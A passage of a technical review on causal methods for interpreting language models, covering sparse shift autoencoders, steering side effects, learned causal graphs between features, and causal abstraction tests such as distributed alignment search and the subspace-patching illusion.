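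Without the limit on non-zero entries, the theory guarantees recovery only up to an invertible linear map, which is not enough for steering. For example, the learned coordinates could be colour plus texture and colour minus texture. These would reconstruct every pair perfectly, but a developer who used one column of W₂ to turn the pink frame grey would also change its texture. Finding a combination of columns that changes only colour would require pairs known to differ only in colour, and the method was meant to avoid needing such pairs.

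### Why mixing makes shifts less sparse

The sparsity limit rules out such mixtures. The table counts the non-zero coordinates for three kinds of pair, first with the true coordinates, then with only the second mixed, then with both mixed.

| What changes in the pair | Colour; texture | Colour; colour plus texture | Colour plus texture; colour minus texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
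| Texture only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, if equally common | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |

A learned coordinate that mixes several concepts is non-zero whenever any of them changes, unless the changes cancel exactly. Because the mixing is invertible, we can match each learned coordinate with a different true concept that it contains. Each coordinate is then non-zero at least as often as its matched concept changes. If it contains another concept, it is also non-zero in the pairs where only that other concept changes, which raises the average number of non-zero coordinates. Setting β to the true average number of changes therefore leaves only the true coordinates, up to order and scale.

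This argument needs a diversity condition. For every concept k, the pairs in which k stays the same must together include changes in every other concept. If colour never changed without texture, the argument could not rule out a texture coordinate that also contained colour. The condition permits correlated concepts, and even pairs in which all concepts but one change. The argument also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, so that exact cancellation has probability zero. Strictly speaking, a yes-or-no concept violates this second condition.

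The theorem relies on counting non-zero entries, but that count is hard to optimise, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. This sum can favour coordinates that mix concepts. Suppose colour and texture have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each changes by one unit when it changes at all. With the true coordinates, the sum is 1 for pairs that change one concept and 2 for pairs that change both. With the fully mixed coordinates, rescaled so that the columns of W₂ have length 1, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, for every pair. The mixed coordinates therefore have the lower average when more than 41% of pairs change both concepts. The same problem leads ordinary sparse autoencoders to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

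Joshi and colleagues say that suitable pairs are easy to obtain, since one can draw any two sentences from an existing collection such as Wikipedia. But two random sentences differ in many ways, and the theorem allows at most as many varying concepts as the activation has coordinates. The gap between theorem and method matters most for pairs in which nearly everything changes. The experiments mainly use pairs built around one or two concepts.

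### Results on Gemma and Pythia

For the simplest tests, Joshi and colleagues made lists of 100 to 200 word pairs. The words in some pairs differed in language, others differed in gender, and one list had equal numbers of pairs that differed in language, gender or both. In the "correlated" list, each pair consisted of a profession's name in English and its translation in either French or German. The other datasets contained longer texts about truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and the gender and occupation of people in biographies.

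The table gives the MCC for Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on general text, and the linear probe was trained on the concept labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French and German ("correlated") | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
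| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method beat GemmaScope on every dataset, but by a large margin only on the French and German pairs. On refusal, which matters more for alignment, the difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.04), and the probe did far better than either method. A developer who already has labels for refusal would do better to train a probe on them.

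The large gap also depends on the model. On Pythia-70M, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 on the French and German pairs, and a public sparse autoencoder scored 0.70. On sycophancy, the sparse shift autoencoder did worse than the public one (0.43 against 0.49), while the probe reached 0.98.

Joshi and colleagues measured steering by the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the actual difference in activations, using new pairs that differed in one concept. Their method generally scored highest, with the clearest advantages where two concepts varied. Their English-to-French vector, learned from words for occupations, also transferred well to words for household objects, whereas vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This is encouraging, but going from one list of nouns to another is a small change compared with going from a test set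 to real conversations.

One result suggests that a higher MCC does not always mean better steering. When Joshi and colleagues gave the encoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the MCC on the word lists fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but the steering vectors became more accurate. They conclude that the MCC alone is not enough to compare models.

The only test on generated text used the biographies. Joshi and colleagues chose the column of W₂ that correlated best with the gender labels, added it at Gemma's last layer, and had the model continue prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Female pronouns became common at a lower steering strength than they did with GemmaScope.

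Steering also made some of the published continuations ungrammatical. At the highest strength, the model continued "walked into the boardroom and", from a sentence about a chief executive, with "herself in a glass cage". At lower strengths, several continuations put "her" where the grammar called for a verb. The vector seems to have made female pronouns more likely as the next word even where they didn't fit, which is a cruder change than making the character a woman. This is a risk of steering at the last layer, where the model has little computation left to adapt the rest of the sentence.

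Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say that using their method for alignment requires larger tests on more complex data. They don't claim that the method is better than sparse autoencoders in general.

### One feature, several effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), including two of the inventors of sparse shift autoencoders, tested the method more severely in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They could also set how often two of the concepts occurred together.

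The results looked good on the usual scores. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features. The MCC of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady however strongly the concepts were correlated, as the theory predicts, but linear probes scored higher until the correlation reached about 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues then steered toward each concept value, such as "past tense", by taking the feature that correlated best with it and setting that feature to five times its highest normal strength. They used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the total effect on all values of the other concepts. The table gives average selectivity when the correlation between two of the concepts in the training data was low (0.1) or high (0.9).

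| Method | Pythia-70M, low | Pythia-70M, high | Gemma-2-2B, low | Gemma-2-2B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder (the basic type) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.37 means that each unit of intended change came with about 2.7 units of unintended change. The unintended change is summed over seven to nine concept values, so each one changed about a third as much as the intended concept, on average. That is still a lot for a method meant to change one concept at a time. The TopK autoencoder, which has no comparable guarantee, was more selective than the sparse shift autoencoder in all four settings. Some concepts did much better than average, with a best score of 1.29 for the sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia.

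Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interfere with one another by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. So each feature affects several concepts by itself, even if it responds to only one. The features that detect a concept in the input may be different from those that control it in the output, as earlier work suggested.

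Because the effects are additive, a developer might be able to cancel a side effect by steering a second feature in the opposite direction. But the developer would have to know about the side effect and be able to measure it, which again requires labels. The experiment also covers only four concepts in artificial text, and setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may push the model into states it never normally enters.

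### Making the features perpendicular

Another approach is to change the features so that they overlap less. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.3 units along the second. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add a penalty on such overlaps to the training loss of a sparse autoencoder:

λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summing over all pairs of features i and j

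They justify this by the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one feature should not alter the effects of the others. Their theorem applies to a simplified model that computes each feature's strength by taking a dot product with its direction. The theorem bounds the average error after an intervention by two terms, one for interference already present and one that grows with the squared size of the intervention. Both terms shrink as the feature directions get closer to perpendicular.

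They can't shrink to zero, however, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features and an activation in Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 coordinates, so at most 2,304 features could be perpendicular to one another. By a standard inequality, the squared cosines between a feature and all the others must add up to at least 27 on average, so the theorem's bound stays large even for the best possible arrangement. The interference may matter less in practice, because it can be spread across many features, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and the autoencoder keeps only the 20 strongest features for each token.

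Miller and colleagues inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on math problems. They were therefore building a model that is easier to steer, rather than finding the concepts in an existing one. They identified 12 features for male first names and swapped one name's feature for another's in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

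Two direct measures of interference gave a less clear result. The share of the original wording that survived the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strictest penalty, and it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 under the two weaker ones. The other measure, which compared the features active before and after the swap, also improved slightly under the strictest penalty and worsened under the weaker ones. If less overlap always meant less interference, the weaker penalties should have helped a little.

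The task was also a lenient test because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a person's name has no effect on the answer to a word problem. A harder test would change something that affects the answer, such as the number of letters a character writes, and check that the answer changes correctly while everything else stays the same. Mueller and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their features barely interacted but still affected several concepts.

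### Side effects beyond a few concepts

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. Steering towards one behaviour could affect a second much more than steering towards the second affected the first. Overlap between directions cannot explain this asymmetry by itself, because the cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order. Making features perpendicular would therefore probably not remove all side effects.

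However, Ong and colleagues could largely predict the side effects before steering. The size of the side effects depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the model's unsteered activations helped predict their direction. A developer with a list of behaviours to protect may find such predictions more useful than a guarantee that holds only if the model represents every concept linearly.

Side effects also tend to grow with the strength of the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects for the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Some weak interventions improved behaviour they weren't aimed at, but stronger steering generally did more damage. No activation steering method had a better overall trade-off than asking for the desired property in the prompt. The experiments on steering matrices, sparse shift autoencoders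 and perpendicular features did not include prompting as a baseline, so they don't show whether any of these methods would beat it.

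## Can the causal links between concepts be learned too?

Suppose a method did separate the defect, the sentiment and the length of every kettle review. A developer makes a review angrier and sees it grow longer. The steering vector may have changed length by mistake, or anger may have lengthened the review, as it does in the toy model. The developer could distinguish these cases with a causal graph over the concepts, but not with only a list of them. If the graph is defect → sentiment → length, the developer could also predict that intervening on the defect will change the other two concepts, while intervening on length will change neither.

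### Links across tokens and within a token

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add such a graph to a sparse autoencoder. Let xₜ be the activation at token t in one layer, and zₜ the list of concept strengths at that token. Their model is

xₜ = A zₜ

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + M zₜ + εₜ

Each entry of B₁ gives the effect of one concept on another at the next token, and B₂ gives the effects two tokens later. The matrix M contains "instantaneous" links between concepts at the same token, which cannot form a loop. The noise terms εₜ are independent across concepts and tokens. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the size of the estimated noise, and, to keep the number of links small, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the B matrices and M.

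The guarantee comes from *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024), which introduced a nonlinear method called IDOL. It concerns the network that joins two concepts whenever they remain dependent after all the others are known. Apart from smoothness, there are three conditions:

- **Variability**: earlier concepts change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
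- **Sparsity**: no concept has a neighbour that is also joined to all its other neighbours.
- **Different histories**: two concepts linked at the same token have different direct causes at earlier tokens.

If the learned network also has as few links as possible, the theorem guarantees that it recovers the graph. In the linear version, the network recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

Sparsity matters because a preference for few links doesn't rule out every blend of concepts. Suppose "legal document" is linked to "appeals" and to everything else that "appeals" is linked to. Mixing some of "legal document" into the "appeals" coordinate then creates no new links. Broad concepts like "legal document" are probably common in text. The condition on histories helps determine the direction of a link. If an earlier concept affects "month" directly but not "full date", the pattern of dependence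 shows whether "month" affects "full date" or the reverse.

As written, the variability condition appears impossible to meet in the one-lag case that the linear proposition covers. It requires concepts two tokens back to alter the distribution of every concept in a window of later tokens, even the ones furthest away. But with a single lag, concepts two tokens back have no further effect once the token in between is known.

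Older results on linear ICA cover part of the gap, since they can identify non-Gaussian noise terms. They do not settle which concepts those terms belong to. With one lag, define uₜ = zₜ − M zₜ. Then

uₜ = B₁(I − M)⁻¹uₜ₋₁ + εₜ

so the variables in uₜ fit the data equally well with no instantaneous links at all. This resembles the earlier kettle example, in which a noise term could take the place of sentiment. Only the number of links favours z over u, and the margin can be small. In a simulated example with three concepts, the true model has six links (counting a concept's effect on its own later value) and the alternative has seven.

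### Scaling up

IDOL and similar methods compute a Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives between variables, at each training step. Song and colleagues estimate that computing one takes about ten seconds at several thousand dimensions, so a million steps would take almost four months. In their tests, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS, a method that uses interventions, failed above 16. In a linear model, the derivatives are the entries of the B matrices and M. Song and colleagues' own method ran on simulated data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, and its MCC stayed at about 0.9.

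This is a large improvement in scale, but the MCC is weak evidence about the instantaneous links. In these simulations, each concept received half the value of its neighbour at the same token. A method that ignored those links and recovered u instead of z would still score about 0.87, assuming the coordinates of u are roughly uncorrelated and equally variable. The three-concept test is better evidence because its plots of the learned matrices closely matched the true B and M.

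### Links found in a language model

For the real test, Song and colleagues trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens and lags of up to 20. They kept the largest coefficient across lags. Some of the links were:

| From | To | When | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | Later token | 0.99 |
| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | Later token | 0.81 |
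| Volume number in a court citation | Volume number with series | Same token | 0.23 |
| Code tags | Content of the code | Same token | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Same token | 0.02 |

In court documents, they also found a delayed link from "appeals" to "affirmed". To check this kind of link, they compared legal texts with texts that lacked the pattern, and divided the coefficient for the relevant pair of features by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The score was 19.95, against 0.54 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder followed by a regression. The gap was smaller for XML files (8.63 against 0.94) and emails (2.66 against 0.74). This score favours sparse matrices, though, because when most coefficients are near zero, their standard deviation is tiny and any remaining link gets a high score. A regression with the same sparsity penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

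A bigger worry is that the labels for a single feature can vary widely. If a feature has several unrelated meanings, a link between two features can't be read as a link between two concepts. Feature 2592 represents a geographical location in one example, and "decision", "research", "magazine" or "module" in others. One published link runs from feature 1657 to feature 1124, and is explained as formal keywords leading to descriptive adjectives. Another runs in the opposite direction, and is explained as an encoding label leading to tags such as "UTF-8".

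Song and colleagues acknowledge that their clearest links follow explicit syntactic patterns, and they leave more abstract relations to future work. Their main examples use 3,072 features for activations with 768 coordinates, and the proof relies on other work on sparse codes to cover this case.

### A graph from three styles of story

Differences between datasets can also reveal the causal graph. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, assume linear mixing, linear causal links and several datasets, called environments, that share one graph but differ in the strength of its links. They prove that d sufficiently varied environments identify the graph over d concepts exactly, but the concepts may stay partly mixed. If one concept causes a second, and also causes everything the second one causes, the learned version of the second may contain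 some of the first. They show that this ambiguity is basically unavoidable in their setting.

Their algorithm, LiNGCReL, needs each concept's noise to have the same distribution in every environment, and different concepts to have different noise distributions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops both requirements, though at most one noise term may be Gaussian. Its algorithm, CREATOR, applies ICA to each environment and looks for a component that is independent of what remains after subtracting that component's influence. Only a concept with no causes among the others passes this test in every environment. CREATOR removes that concept, searches for the next, and deletes unnecessary links at the end. It did better than LiNGCReL in simulations with two to seven concepts.

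Chen and colleagues then tried both algorithms on language models. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles (news, fairy tales and plain text), which served as the environments. The latent factors were meant to be a story's background, condition and ending. They ran the stories through six language models and used random projections to compress the final-layer activations to 30 numbers per story.

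No true values exist for such factors, so Chen and colleagues made a substitute. When they prompted for each story, they also requested two- or three-word keywords for its background, condition and ending. They fed these keywords to the same six models and trained a small network to predict the recovered factors from the resulting activations. They labelled the factor that the background keywords predicted best "background", chose "condition" in a similar way, and labelled the remaining factor "ending". They used common sense to decide the correct graph, in which the background affects the condition and the ending, and the condition affects the ending. The table gives the number of language models for which each algorithm found the expected arrows.

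| Arrow | CREATOR | LiNGCReL |
|---|---|---|
| Background → condition | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Condition → ending | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Background → ending | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All three | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

An algorithm that drew all three arrows but ordered the factors at random would get half the arrows right on average, and the whole graph right one time in six. LiNGCReL did about that well, with 8 of 18 arrows and one complete graph. CREATOR found 15 of 18, which is clearly better, but all six models read the same stories, so these are not six independent tests. The expected graph also has an arrow between every pair of factors, so the study can't show whether CREATOR leaves out arrows that don't belong. For this graph, the theorem also allows "condition" to contain some of the background, and "ending" to contain some of the background and the condition, so only the background is sure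 to be separate. Chen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

### When the simplest explanation is unique

Among models that fit equally well, Song and colleagues prefer those with fewer links. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2025 paper by Kong, Xie and colleagues (not the survey with the same main title), makes this preference its central principle, "causal minimality", which is the assumption that the true causal model is the simplest of those that explain the data.

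The paper studies hierarchies in which parts cause wholes. If "bicycle" caused the wheels, frame and handlebars separately, these parts would be independent of one another among bicycles, and the model would need many extra links to represent how the wheels attach to the frame. If the arrangement of the parts determines whether something is a bicycle, restricting attention to bicycles makes the parts dependent without extra links, which statisticians call a selection effect.

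The parts can be recovered only if, for each part, there is a set of wholes that have only that part in common. Suppose cats have fur and eyes, owls have feathers and eyes, and rugs have fur and tassels. Cats and owls share only eyes, and cats and rugs share only fur. The theorem applies to any other model that produces the same data and gives no concept more parts than it truly has. Under the paper's conditions, which include enough variation between wholes, that model's concepts must match the true ones one to one, up to an invertible function of each.

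So the simplest explanation is unique only among models that already have the right levels, with arrows running from parts to wholes. The limit on parts also depends on their true number, which nobody knows for real images.

The experiments use image generators, not language models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces a picture by removing noise in steps, setting the overall layout early and the details late. Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three noise levels and recorded which features were active together. They then applied the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers a causal graph from tests of conditional independence, to these records. In one graph, a feature for a cat's whole face was linked to features for smaller regions, such as the eyes and mouth. Steering the face feature changed the whole face and the fur, while steering the eye feature changed only the eyes.

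The method also worked well for removing unwanted content. On one set of prompts designed to elicit nudity, the rate of detected nudity fell from 98.7% to 0.66%, with little loss of quality on ordinary prompts. A few rival methods did slightly better on other sets. Sparsity helped only up to a point. With 10 active features at the middle noise level, the features covered 48% of the area of test images of pandas. With 4 they covered 26%, and with 100 they covered 37% and overlapped much more.

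These are real interventions on the image generator, so they are good evidence that the features control the picture, but weaker evidence for the causal links between them. Steering the face feature shows what that feature does. Testing its links would also require checking whether the features linked to it change more than similar unlinked features.

### What an arrow describes

In the theory behind the cat graph, the eyes help cause the face. The image generator determines the face before adding the eyes, so its computation runs in the opposite direction. Kong and colleagues intend their graph to describe the real-world process that produced the data. An arrow fitted to activations could also describe patterns in the training text or the model's own computation.

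Any of three relationships would give a positive coefficient on the link from "appeals" to "affirmed". In the world, an appeal leads to a ruling. In the text, the two words appear in that order in court documents, and the type of document could be a confounder that makes both likely. In the model, a representation of "appeals" might help produce a later representation of "affirmed".

The last reading cannot be true in its most direct form, where each link is a direct cause in the model's computation. Song and colleagues' links all connect features within one layer, but each layer takes its input only from the layers below. If we keep the text fixed and change a feature at one layer, nothing else at that layer changes, at the same token or any later one. The links may still reflect shared causes in lower layers.

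Links between layers avoid this problem but can still mislead. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse regression to predict the features of each layer of GPT-2 small from those of the layer before. One of the resulting links runs from eating to hunger, although hunger usually comes first. Another joins hunger to words ending in "-self", probably because they often occur in the same sentences. There is some evidence that the method captures the model's computation. On 17 test cases with known circuits, its graphs had 3.16 wrong edges on average, compared with 2.98 for a leading method that estimates the effects of interventions.

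A test that sounds causal may not show whether the learned links are right either. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fits a graph to features from one layer of GPT-2 Medium. To score the graph, it sets a concept to zero and uses the graph itself to calculate the effect on neighbouring concepts. It never changes GPT-2's activations, so the score shows only which concepts have strong outgoing arrows in the graph.

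To test the computational reading, one could keep the text fixed, change the "appeals" feature at a low layer, and measure "affirmed" at a later token and a higher layer. "Affirmed" should change roughly as the graph predicts, and more than features with no arrow from "appeals". To test whether the arrow describes the text, one could refit the graph, without changing the language model, on court documents edited so that "affirmed" no longer follows "appeals". If the arrow disappears, it mostly described the original documents.

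Neither experiment would show what causes what in a courtroom, because that requires evidence about courts. Causal links in the generated stories are easier to test, because GPT-4, which wrote them, is available. One could have GPT-4 rewrite a story with the same background but a new condition, and see whether the ending changes. This would test whether the condition affects the ending when GPT-4 writes a story, but not whether the same link exists inside the six models that read the stories.

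## How can we tell whether the model itself uses a recovered factor?

To test whether a network computes with a certain factor, a researcher can express the hypothesis as a small causal model, then check whether the network responds to interventions in the same way as the model. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, because we can read every weight and activation, but we lack an algorithm that is both faithful to those facts and understandable to people. They show that many existing methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering, fit into this framework.

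### Swapping one variable between two inputs

The test needs a small, readable high-level model, the network, and an alignment between them. The alignment assigns each high-level variable to some part of the network's activations and translates values from the network to the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model.

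Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a toy network that we can apply to kettles. Suppose a shop gives a refund only if the kettle is broken and the customer has a receipt. The high-level model has one variable for each fact and answers yes if both are true. The network receives x₁ = 1 for a broken kettle and x₂ = 1 for a receipt, and computes

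h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means yes. The network gives the correct answer in all four possible cases. A natural guess is that h₁ stores "broken" and h₂ stores "receipt".

We can test the guess with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that copies one part of the activation from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Suppose the base input is about a working kettle with a receipt, and the source input is about a broken kettle with a receipt. In the high-level model, copying "broken" from the source into the base changes the answer to yes.

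| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 (no) |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 (yes) |
| Base, with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 (no) |
| Base, with 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 (yes) |

Copying h₁ gives the wrong answer, so the guess fails even though the network answers correctly on all ordinary inputs. Copying the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ works because it equals x₁. The network represents the two facts separately, along axes rotated 20 degrees from its neuron axes.

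The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer. This score can be high even when the alignment is wrong. The wrong guess about h₁ passes 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source. Even a swap that did nothing would pass 12, because copying "broken" should not change the answer in those pairs.

### Learning where a variable is stored

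Finding the right axes was easy here because we could read them off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns them. The researcher writes down a high-level model and chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. For every pair of inputs, the high-level model supplies the answer that the network ought to give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of the activation space until swapping the chosen coordinates produces those answers. The network's own weights stay fixed. With a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

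a_base + (d·(a_source − a_base)) d

so everything perpendicular to d keeps its value from the base run. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and the researchers applied it to the language model Alpaca.

In one of the original experiments, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to return true if both pairs matched or neither did, and false otherwise. The high-level model compared the objects within each pair and then compared the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. The subspace for the first comparison could not be broken down into a representation of the first object's identity, so the network seemed to have computed whether the objects matched rather than merely stored them.

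In the other experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for "the first word implies the second". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so it stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. A perfect score therefore shows that the swap has the predicted effects, but the variable may still be mislabeled.

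The choice of high-level model also matters, because DAS tests only the hypothesis it is given, and several algorithms may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy of first proposing an algorithm and then looking for it "what-then-where."

### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, applies the three kinds of causal question to claims about language models, with refusal as its main example.

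| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Association**: do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| **Intervention**: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
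| **Counterfactual**: on this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked in this one run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The first gap may come from a confounder. For example, an earlier layer may detect an alarming topic and separately affect both the activations under study and the refusal. Intervening on those activations rules this out, but only for the prompts and the type of change that the researcher tried.

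The third row is less clear than it looks. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching can't answer counterfactual questions, because it lacks a structural model saying what to hold fixed. But a network's own equations are a complete structural model, and once the random seed for sampling is fixed they contain no unknown noise. Anyone with the weights can rerun the jailbroken prompt with a changed activation and see what happens. The real difficulty comes with questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, one must know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm. (Counterfactuals about the world behind a text are harder again, since nobody can rerun the world.)

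The paper also classifies interchange interventions inconsistently. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues place them below counterfactual evidence because these interventions test a pattern across pairs of inputs, but the checklist at the end lists them as counterfactual.

### Sufficient and necessary components

Suppose two parts of a model can each detect a harmful request, and the model refuses if either one does. Activating the first part makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, so that part is sufficient for refusal. But it isn't necessary, because when it is switched off, the model still refuses harmful prompts using the second part. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the first experiment alone that this part is the model's only refusal mechanism, or from the second alone that it has nothing to do with refusal.

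Patching shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, on average, over the tested prompts. It does not show that the component is necessary, or that it is the only one sufficient to shift the output. Joshi and colleagues treat inferring either from patching as one of the most common gaps between evidence and claim. They endorse an existing recommendation to test in both directions, by restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is missing and corrupting it in a run where the behaviour is present. A developer who wants to switch off a dangerous behaviour usually needs to know that the component is necessary, since a backup route would leave the behaviour intact.

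### How often claims outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated each claim twice, once for the kind of evidence its method can supply and once for the kind its wording suggests. Excluding one purely conceptual claim, the wording suggested stronger evidence than the method could supply in 53.5% of cases (95% confidence interval roughly 44–63%). Most of these gaps were a single step, typically a patching result described with a phrase like "the circuit". About one claim in eight was two steps too strong, such as a probing result reported as what the model "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

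Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original ratings under human supervision. When seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, the share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus at 42%. Agreement on how strongly a claim was worded fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating. The share drops to 47% if claims whose only fault is a conventional verb or the word "the" are not counted as overstated. The researchers also did not choose the papers by formal sampling, and they warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

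The paper is also inconsistent about the word "encodes", and doesn't mention this. The pilot's instructions classify it as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist's standard, using the word in a probing paper is not an error. The pilot is decent evidence that researchers, including those who ran it, use causal words loosely, but it can't show how many of them believe something false about their models.

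### Effects that the intervention creates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an interchange intervention on a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model does not use that subspace in its normal operation.

A simple example is an activation with two numbers. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second drives the output but is zero for both prompts. Prompt A therefore has the activation (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0). Neither direction carries the concept to the output, because the first is disconnected and the second is dormant.

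Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The formula for the swap gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The patch used the difference in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one. DAS searches for any direction that has the desired effect, so it will easily find this diagonal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as assuming that functionally irrelevant activity lies in its own subspace, perpendicular to the variables, but the direction learned here is half irrelevant activity.

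Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". Using DAS, they identified a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to store the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Replacing the layer's activation along this direction had an effect that replacing the entire activation did not.

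MLP layers are especially prone to this because they expand an activation and then compress it again. The compression step discards many directions, so the search can find many disconnected ones. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They argue that the residual stream is generally a safer place to look, and further experiments on the model's components supported the direction they found there.

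Other researchers dispute whether the MLP result is an illusion. One can also describe the layer as containing two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. In the toy example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −1, which offsets the +1 from the first. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction.

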